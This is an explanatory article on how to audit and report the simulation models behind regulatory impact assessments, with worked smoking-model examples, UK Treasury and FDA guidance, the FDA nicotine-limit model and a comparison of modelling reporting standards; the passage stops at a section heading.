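# Auditing and reporting the simulation models used in regulatory impact assessment

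## What a regulatory impact assessment is and where simulation models enter it

A regulatory impact assessment is the official document that estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed rule before a government adopts it. The department or agency that wants the rule usually writes the assessment and publishes it so that legislators, businesses and the public can follow the reasoning. Many of the figures come from simple arithmetic, such as multiplying the number of affected firms by the cost of a new label. Effects that build up over decades are harder to estimate, so officials often use a simulation model, which applies a set of rules to compute how a population or system changes over time under stated assumptions. An error in the model can make a bad rule look good, or the reverse, and few readers of the assessment could detect it. This is why there is interest in auditing such models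 and in reporting them fully enough to make an audit possible.

### What an assessment contains and who writes it

Under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), a department must prepare an impact assessment for any measure with a net direct cost or saving to business of more than £10 million a year. The assessment gives the reason for intervening, the options considered (including ones that involve no regulation) and the expected costs and benefits, in money where possible. One of its headline figures is the net present social value, which is the total benefits to society minus the total costs, after each is converted to its value today so that a pound in thirty years counts for less than a pound now.

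Unless the measure is exempt, the department sends an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body, before ministers agree on a preferred rule. The final assessment goes to Parliament alongside the legislation. Some years after the rule takes effect, the department is supposed to review whether it worked, but departments often miss this review. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, the committee's chair, Stephen Gibson (2026), counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May.

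Under Executive Order 12866, a US agency proposing one of the largest rules should assess its costs, its benefits and the "reasonably feasible alternatives", quantify them as far as it can, and publish the analysis once the rule appears in the Federal Register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget explains how to do this in Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office issued the circular in 2003, revised it in 2023, and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025. Anyone checking a US analysis from 2024 therefore has to find out which version its writers followed.

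### Why some rules need a simulation

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. Analysts project the first as the policy scenario and the second as the baseline scenario, because nobody can observe both. They can easily get the baseline wrong by assuming that today's figures will not change. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the baselines in US analyses from 2008 to 2010 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the average was 2.4. Of 72 rules, four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency gave no evidence for its baseline. These grades are old and come from a single think tank.

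Where other places have already adopted a similar rule, analysts can measure its effect there and apply the estimate to their own case. If the rule has no precedent, they have to build the estimate from parts. For a tobacco rule, these might be how many people smoke now, how many quit each year, how much longer a quitter lives, and a judgement of how the rule would change those numbers. Kenneth Warner, a tobacco researcher at the University of Michigan, gave the example of a limit on nicotine in cigarettes, noting that there was little direct evidence for either its intended or its unwanted effects. His remarks appear in *Simulation Modeling in Tobacco Regulatory Science* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium held by the Center for the Assessment of Tobacco Regulations (CAsToR). He also cited the modeller Joshua Epstein's argument that anyone who predicts a policy's effect is already using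 a model, even if only an unexamined mental one, and that the choice is whether to write it down.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a town has 200 smokers, with no new smokers and no deaths. Without a proposed rule, 5% of the remaining smokers would quit each year. Officials expect the rule to raise that to 10%. If *q* is the yearly quit rate, the number still smoking after *n* years is 200 × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

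| Year | Baseline scenario (5% quit) | Policy scenario (10% quit) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 190.0 | 180.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 180.5 | 162.0 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 171.5 | 145.8 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 162.9 | 131.2 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 154.8 | 118.1 | 36.7 |

After five years the estimated effect is 36.7 fewer smokers. (The numbers are fractional because they are averages.) The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of five years. The gap widens until year 13, when it reaches about 52 smokers, and then closes, because the town has no new smokers and both columns fall toward zero.

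The two quit rates are parameters, meaning numbers fed into the model. The model structure is everything else in the model, which here means two states (smoker and former smoker), a one-way link between them, a time step of one year, and a single outcome, the number of smokers. Changing either one can alter the rule's estimated effect. If smokers would have been quitting at 7% a year anyway, the baseline scenario ends at 139.1 and the estimated effect is only 21.0 fewer smokers. With the original rates but a structure in which a tenth of former smokers return to smoking each year, the two scenarios end at 162.9 and 132.8, and the effect is 30.1.

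Verification means checking that the model matches its specification. Suppose a programmer misread the specification and subtracted 5% of the original 200 smokers, or ten people, every year instead of 5% of those still smoking. The program would show 150 smokers after five years. The same error in the policy scenario would leave 100, and the estimated effect would rise from 36.7 to 50. Someone checking the results against the formula with a calculator would find the error quickly.

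Validation is checking that the model is fit for its purpose, mainly by comparing its output with observations that were not used to build it. For the town, that means counting smokers five years later, or starting the model in a past year and comparing its output with existing surveys. A program with no bugs can still fail validation. For example, the town model doesn't include people who start smoking, so it would not be useful for assessing a rule meant to stop teenagers from starting.

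### The kinds of model a reader will meet

The town model is a compartmental, or aggregate, model. It sorts people into groups, treats everyone in a group as identical, and moves a share of each group to other groups at every step. Many such models are Markov models, in which the chance of moving depends only on a person's current group. That is a strong assumption for smoking, since someone who quit last week is more likely to relapse than someone who quit twenty years ago. Modellers address this by splitting former smokers into groups by time since quitting.

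A microsimulation models each person separately. It would give each of the 200 smokers a 5% chance of quitting every year and use random numbers to determine who quits. The results therefore vary between runs, with about two runs in three ending within six smokers of 154.8. With a single run of each scenario, the estimated effect could easily be 28 or 46, so modellers average the results of many runs. The method also lets them give each person their own age, smoking history and risk of disease.

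In an agent-based model, the individuals also affect one another. In Warner's example, a young non-smoker who spends time with a smoker of the same age becomes more likely to start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioned an agent-based model from Sandia National Laboratories to study how opinions and tobacco use spread through social networks. It then asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the model. When the Institute of Medicine's *Assessing the Use of Agent-Based Models for Tobacco Regulation* (2015) appeared, the Sandia model was still at an early stage and its builders had not yet published a peer-reviewed paper on it.

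System dynamics models return to totals, which modellers call stocks and flows, and add feedback and delay. For example, they could represent a feedback loop in which fewer smokers lead to fewer shops selling cigarettes, which in turn leads to fewer smokers.

The names for model types vary between sources. Warner treated system dynamics as a variety of aggregate model, while CAsToR's *A primer on computational models in tobacco control* (2026) lists it separately, uses "macrosimulation" for models that move whole populations between states, and adds discrete event simulation, which steps through a sequence of events in time. It is safer to rely on a model's structure than on its name. That structure should follow from the research question. For instance, a study of a menthol ban needs separate starting and quitting rates for menthol and ordinary cigarettes, while a study of smoking in general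 can average the two.

### Why tobacco is the best-documented field

The FDA judges a drug by whether it is safe and effective for the patients who take it. No cigarette could pass that test, so Congress wrote a different one when it put tobacco under the agency in 2009. Before the FDA authorises a new tobacco product or sets a product standard, such as a limit on an ingredient, it must weigh the risks and benefits to "the population as a whole", including non-users. It must consider whether existing users would become more or less likely to stop, and non-users more or less likely to start.

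The two considerations can conflict. An e-cigarette may help some smokers quit and also attract teenagers who would never have smoked, and a clinical trial of smokers cannot show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because it does not include those teenagers. The law requires the FDA to judge effects on the whole population, though not to run a simulation. Much of the harm from smoking appears decades after the first cigarette, so that judgement means comparing a world with the product or rule to a world without it. Mitch Zeller, then director of the agency's tobacco centre, told the 2021 symposium that modelling was a useful way to combine evidence on appeal, addictiveness, toxicity and behaviour into one estimate.

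Much of this work is documented because many people have reason to dispute it. Proposed rules are open to public comment, generally for 30 to 60 days, and the Institute of Medicine observed that the FDA must often plan for a court challenge. Manufacturers also send the agency their own models. In 2020, when the FDA allowed Philip Morris International to market its heated-tobacco product IQOS with claims of reduced exposure, it required the company to report every year on the product's modelled effect on population health and to provide the model or its code with a description of every input. Academic groups reuse a few established models for one policy after another. The FDA has also published a model of a nicotine limit for cigarettes along with outside reviewers' criticisms and its own replies, which is rare. A good share of the academic work comes from centres that the FDA helps to fund,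 including CAsToR, so the number of documents overstates the number of independent opinions.

### How the UK came to check its models, and what an audit needs

In Britain, the push for government-wide checking of models came from a rail contract. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that it would award the InterCity West Coast franchise to First. A rival bidder went to court, and in October the department cancelled the competition. The problem was the model the department used to size the loan that each bidder's parent company had to promise in case the franchise failed. Sam Laidlaw's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* found that officials had mistaken the model's outputs, which were in real terms (with inflation taken out), for cash figures, and so understated the loans by nearly 50%. The model also used a factor of 1.4 to relate economic growth to rail revenue, while the department's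 guidance to bidders gave 1.8.

Arithmetic was only part of the problem. The committee that set the final loans departed from the department's published method and relied on its own view of what was appropriate. Reviewers inside and outside the department had warned of serious risks, but the pressure to finish on time outweighed their warnings. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also attributes the failure to inadequate quality assurance and unclear responsibilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported an estimated bill of £40 million for refunding the four bidders' costs.

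The government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine models across Whitehall, which led to HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013). Departments reported just under 500 "business critical" models, in which an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. About a fifth of these simulated policy options. Professional auditors, internal or external, had checked around a third of the business critical models. Macpherson's eight recommendations included checking models in proportion to their risk and making one named senior person responsible for each model throughout its life. A cross-government working group turned the principles into guidance, HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015), which analysts across government revised in 2025.

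Practice has moved more slowly. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers. That figure is not directly comparable with Macpherson's, because departments were using at least six definitions of "business-critical". In a dozen case studies, the person who checked a model was usually on the same team as the person who built it. The auditors could find no public information about 45 of the 75 models they sampled.

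That last finding is about reporting, not auditing. An audit is a structured check of a model, its documentation and its use in a decision, by someone who did not build the model. Macpherson's review described two depths of audit. An auditor can check whether the calculations are correct, which is slow but may be needed only once, or whether the results look reasonable, which is quicker but has to be done each time someone uses the model. A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a written account of a model must contain. An account can meet the standard even if the model is wrong. For example, a team could fully describe the faulty town model, including its ten quitters a year, and its answer of 50 would still be wrong.

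An auditor without such an account will struggle to verify the model, though, because verification compares a program with its written specification. The West Coast bidders were in roughly that position. Officials thought they could not share the department's model without risking a legal challenge, so the bidders had only the guidance, which gave the factor as 1.8.

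## Starting an audit: the question, the stakes and the model's claims

Before opening the program, the auditor writes down the question the model is used to answer, the decision that depends on the answer and the exact claims people make from it, and then decides how much checking the model needs. The exact claims mattered in the West Coast franchise, where officials read figures in real terms as cash. A one-line note beside each output giving its unit and price basis might have exposed the mistake, but checking the formulas would not have, because every formula could have been right.

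### The question, the decision and the claims

Some of the clearest instructions for this step come from the regulation of medical devices, where manufacturers send the FDA simulations as evidence that, for example, a metal implant will not break. In November 2023 the agency issued guidance on how to show that such a simulation is credible, and it explained the method in a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). The manufacturer begins by stating the "question of interest", which must be narrow and about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Will the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected loading?" is about right.

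The manufacturer then states the "context of use", meaning the model's role in answering that question. The statement covers what the model simulates, where its main inputs come from, which outputs the manufacturer will use, and what other evidence, such as laboratory tests or patient data, it will use alongside them.

The British equivalent is a specification document. Under the 2025 edition of HM Treasury's Aqua Book, the analyst writes it at the start and the person who asked for the work signs it. It sets out the question, the limits of the work, the acceptable level of risk and the amount of checking required. An auditor who arrives after the model is finished may find no such document and have to reconstruct one from the published assessment and what the people involved say. If those people disagree about what the question was, the auditor can already report that as a finding.

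A claim is ready to audit when someone could, at least in principle, find out whether it is true. For the town in the worked example, "the rule will cut smoking" is too vague to audit, but "after five years the town would have 36.7 fewer smokers than if 5% went on quitting each year" is specific enough. A full claim gives the quantity, the population, the date, the baseline scenario, the range and anything the count leaves out. It helps to collect claims from the documents that decision-makers read as well as from the technical report, since those documents tend to omit the conditions attached to the numbers.

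### The Aqua Book: four roles and a risk matrix

HM Treasury says that all analysis needs some checking, in proportion to the harm an error could do and to the size and complexity of the work. It divides the responsibility among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, sets the requirements and finally accepts the result as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the work, carries it out and tests it. The assurer reviews those tests, runs more where necessary and reports errors back to the analyst. The approver examines the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the checking was adequate. A team can fill a role, but one named person is accountable for it.

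On a quick job, one person may hold several of these roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The rule uses the word "shall", which the guidance reserves for requirements that apply in all circumstances. The rule does not specify how separate the two should be, so a checker on the builder's own team, the arrangement that the National Audit Office found most often in its case studies, would meet the minimum. For complex work with high stakes, the guidance moves towards external audit.

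HM Treasury lists ten factors for setting the level of checking. The first is how business-critical the analysis is. Another is how much weight the analysis has in the decision. A model that supplies one part of a broad body of evidence needs less assurance than a model on which the decision depends. An untried method needs more assurance than a familiar one. Reused analysis can need new checks, because its method and assumptions may not suit the new question. Analysis that many people use, such as population projections, may need more checking than any single decision would justify.

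The analyst and commissioner then place the work on a risk matrix, with the likelihood of an error along one side and its effect along the other. The analyst can rarely change the effect, because it depends on the decision, but extra checking can make an error less likely. If the risk is high, under the guidance the team should add checks or, failing that, consider stopping the work or transferring the risk. The team can accept a low risk, but needs the commissioner's agreement to accept a medium one. When time runs short, the team should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which ones remain.

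A weakness of the matrix is that somebody has to estimate how likely an error is before running the checks that would reveal one. The natural person to ask is the model's builder, who is also the person most likely to think the model is sound.

### The FDA's device guidance: influence and consequence

The FDA guidance also grades risk on two axes, but uses model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It may be low if the manufacturer also has animal data, and high if the simulation is the only evidence. Decision consequence is what happens if the decision is wrong, which for a patient can range from minor inconvenience to death. Together they give the "model risk". The FDA's guidance on models in drug development assesses the same two things.

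Model risk then determines how rigorous each check should be. A manufacturer that plans to compare its simulation with bench tests of implants could test one sample, several, or enough for a statistical comparison, and a medium risk could justify testing several. The FDA advises manufacturers to argue in advance that the planned evidence will be enough, to bring that plan to the agency, and to ask again at the end whether the evidence they obtained is enough. Making the argument in advance makes it harder to settle for whatever the tests happen to show.

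Neither axis measures how likely the model is to be wrong. That avoids the Aqua Book's difficulty, since the checks are supposed to establish the model's reliability. But if the stakes are equal, the two axes treat a familiar method and an untried one alike, whereas the British factors would distinguish between them. The guidance covers models that start from first principles, such as the laws of mechanics, and excludes purely statistical models and machine learning. It doesn't cover a model of smoking behaviour, because a tobacco rule is not a medical device, but its questions about influence and consequence can easily be applied to one.

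### A cheap spreadsheet behind a large decision

Suppose a department is considering a £500 grant for households. An analyst spends an afternoon building a spreadsheet that multiplies 2 million eligible households by an expected take-up of 30% and by £500 to get £300 million a year. Ministers have no other estimate, and they are about to commit to five years of grants, or £1.5 billion.

On the FDA scale this is a high-risk model. Its influence is high because it is the only evidence, and a large error would have serious consequences. The model took an afternoon to build, but build time doesn't affect the rating.

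The HM Treasury matrix could give a lower risk rating. An error would have a large effect, but a sheet with one multiplication looks unlikely to contain any, so a team might put the risk in the middle. The guidance says that a review by a suitable expert may be enough for simple analysis. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an error. A slip in the formula is unlikely, but a bad guess at take-up is quite likely, and the scheme costs £600 million a year if 60% of households apply. The guidance defines assurance to include validation as well as the correctness of the calculation, so a careful reader would count the guess, though a hurried one might miss it.

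High scrutiny need not take much time here. A second analyst can rebuild the sheet from its specification in an hour and spend the following week checking the 30% against take-up of earlier grants. The opposite case is an elaborate simulation that a department uses only to illustrate a choice it has already justified by other means. Under the device guidance, an auditor would rate the simulation's influence as low and let most of it pass, while the British factors would still call for more effort because the model is complex. Influence and consequence seem the better criteria for deciding first where an auditor's limited time should go. Novelty, complexity and reuse can then indicate where in the model to look.

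### The FDA's model of a nicotine limit

The FDA's model of a limit on nicotine in cigarettes is a real example with large stakes. Nicotine causes little of the disease directly, but it keeps people smoking. The limit is meant to leave too little nicotine in cigarettes to create or sustain an addiction. The agency described the model in *Methodological Approach to Modeling the Potential Impact of a Nicotine Product Standard* (November 2023). It published the proposed rule, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, in the Federal Register on 16 January 2025. The preliminary impact analysis, by the agency's economists, has the same title, so the two are easy to confuse.

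The rule would allow at most 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco. The hundred leading cigarette brands averaged 17.2 milligrams per gram in 2017. The limit would also cover rolling tobacco, most cigars and pipe tobacco, because smokers could otherwise switch to those. It would not cover e-cigarettes, smokeless tobacco, water-pipe tobacco or "premium" cigars.

The decision is whether to adopt this limit. The model estimates how many fewer Americans would smoke, fall ill and die from tobacco if the limit took effect in 2027 than if it never did. No country has tried such a limit, so the model can't use a measured effect from elsewhere.

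The FDA model is compartmental, like the town model, but has more groups. It sorts tobacco products into two classes, cigarettes and noncombusted products (e-cigarettes, smokeless tobacco, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches). A person can be a never, current or former user of each class, which gives nine use states. A smoker who has never used a noncombusted product and switches completely to e-cigarettes moves from "current cigarettes, never noncombusted" to "former cigarettes, current noncombusted". The model counts men and women separately at each single year of age.

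The model starts from the US population of 2021 and moves forward one year at a time to 2100. Each year, a share of every group starts, quits or switches products, some members die, and births and migration change the totals. The model can include relapse, but the FDA set the relapse rate to zero because it counts someone as having quit only after two years without smoking. In the baseline scenario, the rates of starting and quitting smoking at each age stay constant.

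The model calculates a person's chance of dying by multiplying the probability for someone of the same age and sex who never used tobacco by a relative risk for the person's tobacco-use status. For current users of noncombusted products the relative risk is 1.18, which comes from a study of male smokeless-tobacco users that began in 1982. The agency applied it to e-cigarettes as well because there are no long-term death rates for their users. If the average smoker's risk is 2.5 times that of a never-user, the extra risk from noncombusted products is 0.18 ÷ 1.5, or 12% of the extra risk from smoking.

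The policy scenario keeps this structure and changes people's behaviour from 2027 onwards. It uses estimates that seven specialists gave in 2018 of how many people would quit, switch, use both classes or never start. The model was developed from versions that FDA researchers and colleagues published in 2015 and 2018.

Writing down the question also exposes a mismatch. The FDA economists note that the specialists were asked to imagine a limit of 0.4 milligrams per gram, while the rule proposes 0.7. The agency argues that the research cigarettes in the studies the specialists read, nominally 0.4, probably contained between 0.4 and 0.7. That is plausible, but it applies the specialists' answers to a limit they were not asked about. The agency said that it was running a new elicitation using 0.7.

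### What the model claims

The FDA ran the policy scenario 7,000 times, 1,000 for each specialist, drawing different values from that person's estimates each time. The headline figure is the median result, and the prediction range is the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Claim | Median | Prediction range |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoke in 2027 (baseline 9.1%) | 4.5% | 0.3% to 8.8% |
| Adults who smoke in 2050 (baseline 5.3%) | 0.2% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
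| Additional people who quit within the first year | 12.9 million | 0.8 to 24.8 million |
| Young people who would not start smoking, by 2100 | 47.6 million | 12.6 to 64.1 million |
| Tobacco deaths avoided by 2060 | 1.8 million | 0.4 to 2.0 million |
| Tobacco deaths avoided by 2100 | 4.3 million | 1.6 to 4.6 million |

The range for 2027 runs from smoking almost disappearing within a year to the rule barely changing it. The range for deaths avoided by 2100 is proportionally narrower, but its median of 4.3 million lies close to the top, so the result could fall much further below the median than it could rise above it. The agency traced the low estimates of quitting to two of the seven specialists. Anyone who quotes only the median leaves out what those two expected.

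The range reflects the specialists' uncertainty about behaviour. Inputs such as death rates and baseline smoking trends stay the same in all 7,000 runs, so the range does not cover the model's total error.

The claims need two more conditions to be complete. The death counts leave out any benefit in the first three years after the rule starts, because the agency chose to be cautious. They also cover only the two classes in the model, so they exclude deaths from cigars, pipes and second-hand smoke. The full claim for 2060 is then roughly that a limit starting in 2027 would prevent 1.8 million premature deaths from cigarettes and noncombusted products by 2060, not counting the first three years, compared with a United States where people keep starting and quitting at constant rates.

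### From deaths to dollars

The FDA economists put a monetary value on a slightly different version of the model's output, which is the first thing an auditor should notice. Their figure for deaths avoided also rounds to 1.8 million, but it is a different claim because it runs to 2064 and its baseline assumes that two other proposed rules, against menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars, would take effect in 2025. Their analysis also assumes that 5.9% of smokers would turn to illegal full-strength cigarettes.

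The economists multiplied the number of deaths avoided by the "value of a statistical life", which comes from studies of how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The figure is $13.5 million in 2027, in 2023 dollars, and grows by 1% a year with expected incomes. They then discounted each year's total by 2% a year.

The published figure of $18.7 trillion can be roughly checked by hand if we assume that all 1.8 million deaths occur in 2047, halfway between 2030, when the model begins to count them, and 2064. By then the value of a life has grown to about $16.5 million, which is $10.7 million when discounted over 22 years to 2025. Multiplying by 1.8 million gives $19.2 trillion, so the agency's multiplication is at least of the right size. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, and the same method with a rate of 7% would give $6.7 trillion.

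The model counts illness separately, using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Based on survey answers, average quality of life is 0.809 for a 55-year-old smoker and 0.860 for a non-smoker of the same age. A 55-year-old smoker who quits therefore gains 0.051 of a QALY for that year, worth about $31,000 at $608,512 per QALY, the value that applies soon after the rule starts. The economists acknowledge drawbacks to this method, including that it gives people who switch to e-cigarettes the same gain as those who give up tobacco altogether.

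| Benefits, 2025–2064, present value | Low | Primary | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided, cigarettes and noncombusted products | $3.7 trillion | $18.7 trillion | $20.8 trillion |
| Illness avoided (QALYs) | $3.4 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| Deaths avoided, second-hand smoke | $0.4 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Deaths avoided, cigars, pipes, fires and sudden infant death | $0.1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
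| Total | $7.6 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $33.2 trillion |

The costs come to $58 billion, with a range of $19.3 billion to $76.2 billion. They include moving workers and capital out of cigarette production, lost profits, and withdrawal symptoms among people who quit. The lowest estimate of the benefits is about a hundred times the highest estimate of the costs.

Part of the gap comes from what the economists counted as a cost. Tobacco firms would lose about $20 billion a year in revenue, and federal and state governments would lose $12.5 billion a year in excise tax. The FDA analysis follows standard practice and treats both as transfers, because consumers keep the money and spend or save it elsewhere. The economists did not estimate the loss to smokers who enjoyed ordinary cigarettes. Checking the code cannot settle how much of that loss should count when the product is addictive, because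 that is a question of principle.

The $30.6 trillion includes benefits only through 2064, although the model's projection runs to 2100. Most of the gain to people who never start smoking comes after 2064, and the economists put the benefits from 2065 to 2100 at another $19.1 trillion. The 4.3 million deaths avoided by 2100 and the $30.6 trillion therefore cover different periods, and a summary that puts them side by side would be wrong.

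The economists also used the model to project industry revenue, excise taxes and the fees that fund the FDA's tobacco work, assuming that cigarette sales would fall in proportion to the number of smokers. In their main scenario, smoking falls by 62.5% between 2027 and 2028, and sales fall from 155.1 billion cigarettes to 58.2 billion. In the FDA model document, smoking is already at about half its baseline level in 2027. The difference may come only from the changed baseline and from whether a year's figure describes its start or its end, but an auditor should ask about it.

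### How deep this audit should go

The nicotine model belongs at the top of either scale. All $30.6 trillion in estimated benefits comes from its output. It has somewhat less influence on the decision itself, because clinical trials of low-nicotine cigarettes also support the broader case that the limit would help people quit. A mistake in either direction would have large consequences. Wrongly adopting the limit would upend a market in which Americans spent about $111 billion on cigarettes in 2021, and wrongly rejecting it could lead to deaths on the scale shown in the table above.

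The British factors help to decide where to focus the audit. The method is fairly familiar, since earlier versions went through peer review at journals and outside reviewers examined this one, but the policy is entirely new. The model serves several purposes, and two teams handled the numbers, one in the tobacco centre and one in the office of the agency's head, so the handover between them is an obvious place to look. Errors of a few per cent in the cost estimates hardly matter when the benefits are a hundred times larger. The specialists' numbers and the assumptions common to all 7,000 runs deserve most of the auditor's time.

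### Where the rule stands

The nicotine limit is still a proposal and has no legal force because the FDA has not issued a final rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*, cigarette makers argued in their comments to the agency that 0.7 milligrams per gram is in practice a reduction to zero, which the 2009 tobacco law forbids, and that the agency had not consulted widely enough.

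The $30.6 trillion figure in the FDA's impact analysis now has an outdated baseline and discount rate. The main baseline assumes that the menthol and flavoured-cigar rules are both in place. On 21 January 2025, five days after the nicotine proposal appeared, the White House's regulatory office listed the menthol rule as withdrawn (Medical Economics, *Trump administration nixes proposal to ban menthol cigarettes*). The flavoured-cigar rule was withdrawn too (Tobacco Law Blog, *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars*, 2025). The analysis includes an alternative without the two rules, and its estimated benefit should if anything be larger, since more people would be smoking when the nicotine limit took effect. The 2003 text of Circular A-4, in force again since February 2025, calls for discount rates of 3% and 7%, and the analysis reports results at those rates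 in an appendix.

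## What a model report must contain

Once the claims are listed, the auditor needs the written account of the model, which has two kinds of reader. An official deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know its purpose and where its numbers came from, but will probably never run it. A modeller who wants to rebuild it needs every equation and setting, because one missing detail can change the result.

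### The parts of a complete report

The report should open by stating the question the model addresses, the decision it informs and any uses its builders warn against. It should also state when the results expire. HM Treasury advises analysts to record any conditions the analysis depends on, and suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use it. The FDA's nicotine analysis shows the need for an expiry date, because its baseline was outdated.

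The report must next give the model's structure and equations, including the order in which events happen. In the variant of the town model with relapse, a tenth of former smokers return to smoking each year. This description doesn't specify whether someone can quit and relapse in the same year, so two careful programmers could get different answers from it. The rule's estimated effect after five years is 30.1 fewer smokers, as before, if same-year relapse can't happen, and 28.0 if it can.

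Every parameter needs a source, and every assumption needs an entry in an assumptions log. Under the HM Treasury guidance, the log describes each assumption, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result. It also records who made the assumption, when and why, and who signed it off. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025) extends this to implicit assumptions, such as that people make economically rational choices. Implicit assumptions are the hardest to log because the model's builder may not have noticed making them.

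Readers can use the code to answer questions that the prose leaves open, such as the one about relapse. A model that uses random numbers also needs a record of its settings. *Designing a Data Science simulation with MERITS* (Elliott, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) recommends documenting the number of runs, the software libraries and the random seeds, which are the starting values that let someone else draw the same "random" numbers. The guidance is written for data scientists, but it also applies to policy models. The paper distinguishes publishing the materials needed to rerun a study from documenting the study well enough for someone to re-create it, and treats the second as the minimum.

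The report should list the tests the team ran and the ones it skipped. It should give a range for each result and explain which inputs the range covers. It should name whoever paid for the work and say whether the funder had any say in the results. It should end by describing what the model leaves out and which way each omission probably shifts the result.

Documentation for a small model can be brief. The energy department accepts comments inside a spreadsheet, and a short note or email for the scope. It expects clearer documentation from outside contractors, because there will be fewer chances to ask them questions once the contract ends.

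### One parameter, written badly and well

The baseline quit rate in the town model is 5% a year. The table shows two ways to report it, with invented details.

| | Weak entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Quit rate | Share of adults smoking at the start of a year who are not smoking at its end |
| Value | 5% | 5% a year (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 6.4%) |
| Source | National survey | National health survey, 2024: 50 of 1,000 people who smoked a year earlier had stopped |
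| Use in the model | | Baseline scenario, every year, all ages. The policy rate is a separate 10% |
| Reliability | | Medium. The survey is national, and it counts people who stopped last week |
| Effect on the result | | 48.4 fewer smokers at 3.6%; 25.6 fewer at 6.4% |
| Responsibility | | Names of the analyst and the person who signed it off, with dates; review at the next survey |

The weak entry is correct, and a hurried reviewer would accept it, but it omits two facts. The survey's sampling error alone can move the estimated effect from 36.7 to anywhere between about 26 and 48. And the FDA counts a smoker as having quit only after two years, so its quit rate and this one aren't interchangeable, though a table might list both under the same name.

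The row on use matters because the officials may have meant either that the rule would raise the quit rate to 10% or that it would double the baseline rate. At a baseline of 5%, the two readings give the same result. At 3.6%, the rule leads to 48.4 fewer smokers under the first reading and 28.9 fewer under the second. At 6.4%, the figures are 25.6 and 42.8. A higher baseline therefore makes the rule look weaker under the first reading and stronger under the second. Checking the 5% would not reveal which reading the model uses.

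The report also needs to give the source of the FDA's relative risk for noncombusted products, because readers could otherwise think it was measured in e-cigarette users.

### The main reporting standards

*Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) traces reporting guidelines partly to a credibility crisis in simulation research. Each modelling community wrote its own. Agent-based modellers have ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006 and revised in 2020. STRESS (Strengthening the Reporting of Empirical Simulation Studies) has separate versions for agent-based, discrete event and system dynamics models. TRACE (Transparent and Comprehensive Ecological modelling) developed among ecologists whose models inform decisions such as pesticide approvals.

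In 2012, two professional societies, ISPOR and SMDM, jointly published seven good-practice papers for health economists, including one on transparency and validation. Health economists also have CHEERS 2022 (Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards), which replaced a 2013 checklist. GATHER (Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting) covers estimates of past and present health, such as the number of people with diabetes in each country, and EPIFORGE covers epidemic forecasts.

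| Standard | Main reader | What authors report | Gap for a model behind a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Someone rebuilding an agent-based model | Purpose, individuals and their variables, order of events, starting state, input data, each submodel | Funding and test results |
| STRESS | Someone repeating a simulation study | Objectives, logic, data, run length, software, how to get the code | Funding and comparison with observations |
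| TRACE | A decision-maker or adviser | Decision problem, model, quality of the data, checks on the program, sensitivity, comparison with independent data | Costs and benefits |
| ISPOR-SMDM transparency paper | Any reader, then experts | A free plain-language account with funding, structure, validation and limits; a technical account for experts | Modellers may keep the technical account under a confidentiality agreement |
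| CHEERS 2022 | Editors, reviewers and users of economic evaluations | 28 items, including inputs with ranges, effects on different groups, funding, and whether the model is public | Few items on the model's inner workings |
| GATHER | Users of health statistics | Data sources, methods, uncertainty, how to get the code | Policy scenarios |
| EPIFORGE | Public health officials | Whether the forecast was made in real time, its horizon, uncertainty and accuracy | Policies that take decades to work |

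None of these guidelines fits the nicotine model by itself, so an auditor could reasonably borrow from all three. TRACE comes closest, because it requires authors to begin with the decision and show their testing. CHEERS is a better fit for the economists' conversion of deaths into dollars. ODD is for a different kind of model, but its requirement to report the order of events would help here too.

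A completed checklist is limited evidence of good reporting because the boxes are easy to tick. The weak entry for the quit rate includes a value and a source, so authors could cite it to show that they reported their inputs. An auditor therefore has to read the entry behind each tick.

### What a review of 25 tobacco models found

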